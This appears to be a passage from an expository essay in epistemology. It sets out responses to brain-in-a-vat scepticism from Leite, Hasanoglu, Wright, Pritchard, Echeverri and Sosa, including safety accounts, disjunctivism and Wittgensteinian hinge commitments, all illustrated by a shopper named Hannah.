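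Leite disagrees with Stroud about what a general explanation requires. You can say what knowledge is, and how people meet the conditions for it, while mentioning eyes, light and anything else in the world. The explanation is general as long as it covers every piece of knowledge. You have to leave out facts about the world only if you ask *whether* you know anything about it, or ask for reasons that would justify all your beliefs about it at once.

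If weak externalism is true, a person who asks whether she knows anything about the world has set aside the facts she would need to answer the question. She cannot reach any answer, so her failure to reach a positive one is no sign that she lacks knowledge. Leite compares her to someone who wants to see whether there is furniture in a completely dark room but refuses to turn on the light. He recommends examining our beliefs a few at a time while relying on the others.

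Reasons often depend on how the world works. Damage to your lawn is a reason to think you have moles only if moles cause that kind of damage. If you set aside all your beliefs about the world, you cannot use the damage as evidence for moles, and Leite thinks that for the same reason you cannot use your experience as evidence for anything outside your mind. The request for a general justification can seem natural because we can answer similar requests about smaller subjects. If someone asks how you know anything about physics, for example, you can mention the courses you took. Leite adds that nobody in everyday life has to justify all their beliefs about the world at once before others will accept any of them as justified.

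Leite explains well why we might be unable to answer the general question even though we know a great deal. It is less clear that nobody has a reason to ask it. He accepts that the question would be appropriate if we had good reason to suspect that we knew nothing about the world, and a sceptic thinks that the vat argument gives us such a reason. Leite replies that even if Hannah has to know that she is not in a vat, this does not rule out her using her beliefs about brains and surgeons to show it. The sceptic will say that those beliefs are no help, because Hannah would also have them in a vat. To make this convincing, the sceptic has to defend a claim about evidence and cannot rely only on the generality of Hannah's question.

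Hasanoglu accepts Stroud's question but denies that it can have only a sceptical answer. He distinguishes two rules for someone who wants to examine all her knowledge of the world:

- Assume that you do not know anything about it.
- Do not assume that you know anything about it.

According to Hasanoglu, Stroud adopts the first rule, which makes it impossible to explain how we know about the world. The second rule leaves open whether we know anything. Hasanoglu would add that you should not assume that you know nothing, either. You could then investigate what perceptual experience is. Perhaps seeing partly consists in using your body to deal with the things around you, as when you keep your distance from a man with a knife. If so, a brain in a vat could not have the experience that Hannah has in the market, and she might be able to rule out that she is one by establishing this theory.

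This is a fair objection to the claim that scepticism is inevitable. Hasanoglu admits that we would still need good reasons to accept the theory. Even with those reasons, Hannah would need to know that her experience was the kind that requires a body, not one that merely seemed the same to her. An envatted shopper who had read Hasanoglu's paper would also believe that her experience required a body.

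### Knowing and being entitled to say so

Wright (2008), in *Internal—External*, separates two sceptical paradoxes. One leads to the conclusion that you do not know you have hands, the other to the conclusion that even if you do know it, you are in no position to claim that you do. You might solve the first without solving the second.

Consider a cautious safety theorist who does not assert that vats are remote. She says only that the sceptic is not entitled to the premise that you do not know you are not envatted. For all the sceptic can show, vats are remote and you do know it. Wright thinks this is a reasonable point, but it works in the other direction too. For all the safety theorist can show, vats are close and you do *not* know it. She is therefore not entitled to deny the sceptic's premise, and the second paradox follows:

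1. You are in no position to claim that you know you are not envatted.
2. If you were in a position to claim that you know you have hands, you would be in a position to claim that you know you are not envatted.
3. So you are in no position to claim that you know you have hands.

The safety theorist might answer that you are entitled to make a claim whenever your belief in it is safe, so the sceptic cannot show that you lack this entitlement. Wright argues that this answer undermines the safety theorist's own objection to the sceptic. If entitlement depends on safety, then whether we are entitled to the sceptic's premise depends on which world we are in. The pessimistic twin, who has always believed that she is in a vat, may believe this safely, and she may also safely believe that she does not know she is outside one. So the safety theorist cannot call the sceptic's premise unwarranted without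 assuming that she herself is not in a vat.

Wright concludes that the cautious safety theorist needs another kind of warrant, which people can check by reflection. But if this warrant determines what we may claim, the sceptic can ask whether we have it for the belief that we are not brains in vats, and repeat her original argument with "warrant" in place of "knowledge".

A bolder safety theorist could avoid part of this argument by saying that vat worlds are remote and the sceptic's premise is false, without also showing that the premise is unwarranted. But she would then be making the same claim as Hannah's third line, and the sceptic would ask what entitles her to make it.

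Hannah may therefore have passed on knowledge when she phoned her husband, even if she cannot now defend her claim to it. Pritchard once held a similar view about everyone. According to a review of his book *Epistemic Luck* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he combined a safety account of knowledge with the view that we know we have hands and are not brains in vats but cannot properly claim to know these things. We presuppose them when we justify other beliefs, and he thought practical reasons made it rational to continue.

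### Answers that do not depend on distance

Disjunctivists answer Hannah without mentioning remoteness, since they hold that she can know by reflection that she *sees that* there is asparagus. Echeverri objects that the same problem arises for this reflective knowledge. She can have it *if* her senses are working properly and her surroundings allow her to form reliable beliefs, but she cannot tell by reflection that these conditions hold.

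Pritchard, who defends disjunctivism, replies that Hannah can ignore the vat hypothesis because nobody has given her a reason to believe it. Nobody could give her empirical evidence for it, since the hypothesis casts doubt on all such evidence. Echeverri accepts that it may be rational to ignore a merely raised possibility. But this is not evidence that the possibility is false. If Hannah were in a vat and had the experience of someone telling her so, the hypothesis would be true, yet she would have just as little empirical support for it.

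Echeverri thinks a more modest disjunctivism survives this objection. In everyday life people defend their beliefs by saying what they have seen, and disjunctivists can explain why this is a good reason. But they should not promise that Hannah can still use this reason once she has started to worry about vats.

The other alternative comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein suggested that some certainties have to stay in place for us to doubt or test anything else, just as a door's hinges have to stay in place for the door to turn. Philosophers call these certainties hinge commitments. A common example is the certainty that you have two hands.

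Sosa treats at least some hinge commitments as background assumptions. *Sosa on scepticism and the background* (Pritchard 2024) describes his example of a baseball fielder playing at night. The fielder assumes the lights will stay on. They could easily fail, but it would be negligent of him to worry about them when he should be watching the ball. If he makes the catch, his skill deserves the credit. Similarly, Sosa thinks you can gain knowledge through skill while relying on assumptions you do not know to be true. They may even be unsafe, provided they are true and you have not ignored a specific reason to doubt them.

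On this view, Hannah's knowledge depends on her background assumptions being true, though not on vats being remote. Unlike the fielder, who can look up at the lights, she has no way to check the assumption that she is not in a vat.

Pritchard argues that Sosa's treatment of scepticism goes wrong because Sosa misunderstands hinge commitments. On Pritchard's account, your most basic commitment is that you are not radically mistaken about the world, and your certainty that you have hands is one expression of it. You did not acquire this commitment for reasons, and no reasons could support it, because you rely on it whenever you assess a reason. Carvalho explains in *On the Nature of Hinge Commitments* that Pritchard blames scepticism partly on the mistaken idea that rational evaluation can be universal. We can evaluate any particular belief against a background of others, but not all our beliefs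 together.

Pritchard uses this account to answer the sceptical argument from closure, and disjunctivism to answer the one from underdetermination. If your commitment to not being in a vat is not a belief you could form by deduction, you can know about the asparagus without knowing that you are not in a vat, and closure still holds. This resembles Nozick's concession to the sceptic, except that Pritchard does not regard the missing knowledge as a failure. An obvious objection is that Hannah seems able to reason that if there is asparagus in front of her, she is not a brain in a laboratory with no asparagus in it. Pritchard has to say that when she accepts that she is not such a brain, she does not come to believe it on the basis of this reasoning.

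Hannah might also ask whether her hinge commitments are *true*. Pritchard would say that no one can have reasons for thinking so, and that this is part of what rational assessment is. Echeverri thinks that externalist conditions could play much of the role that philosophers assign to hinges. Either way, a shopper envatted last night would have the same commitments as Hannah and would be just as ready to phone home about the asparagus.
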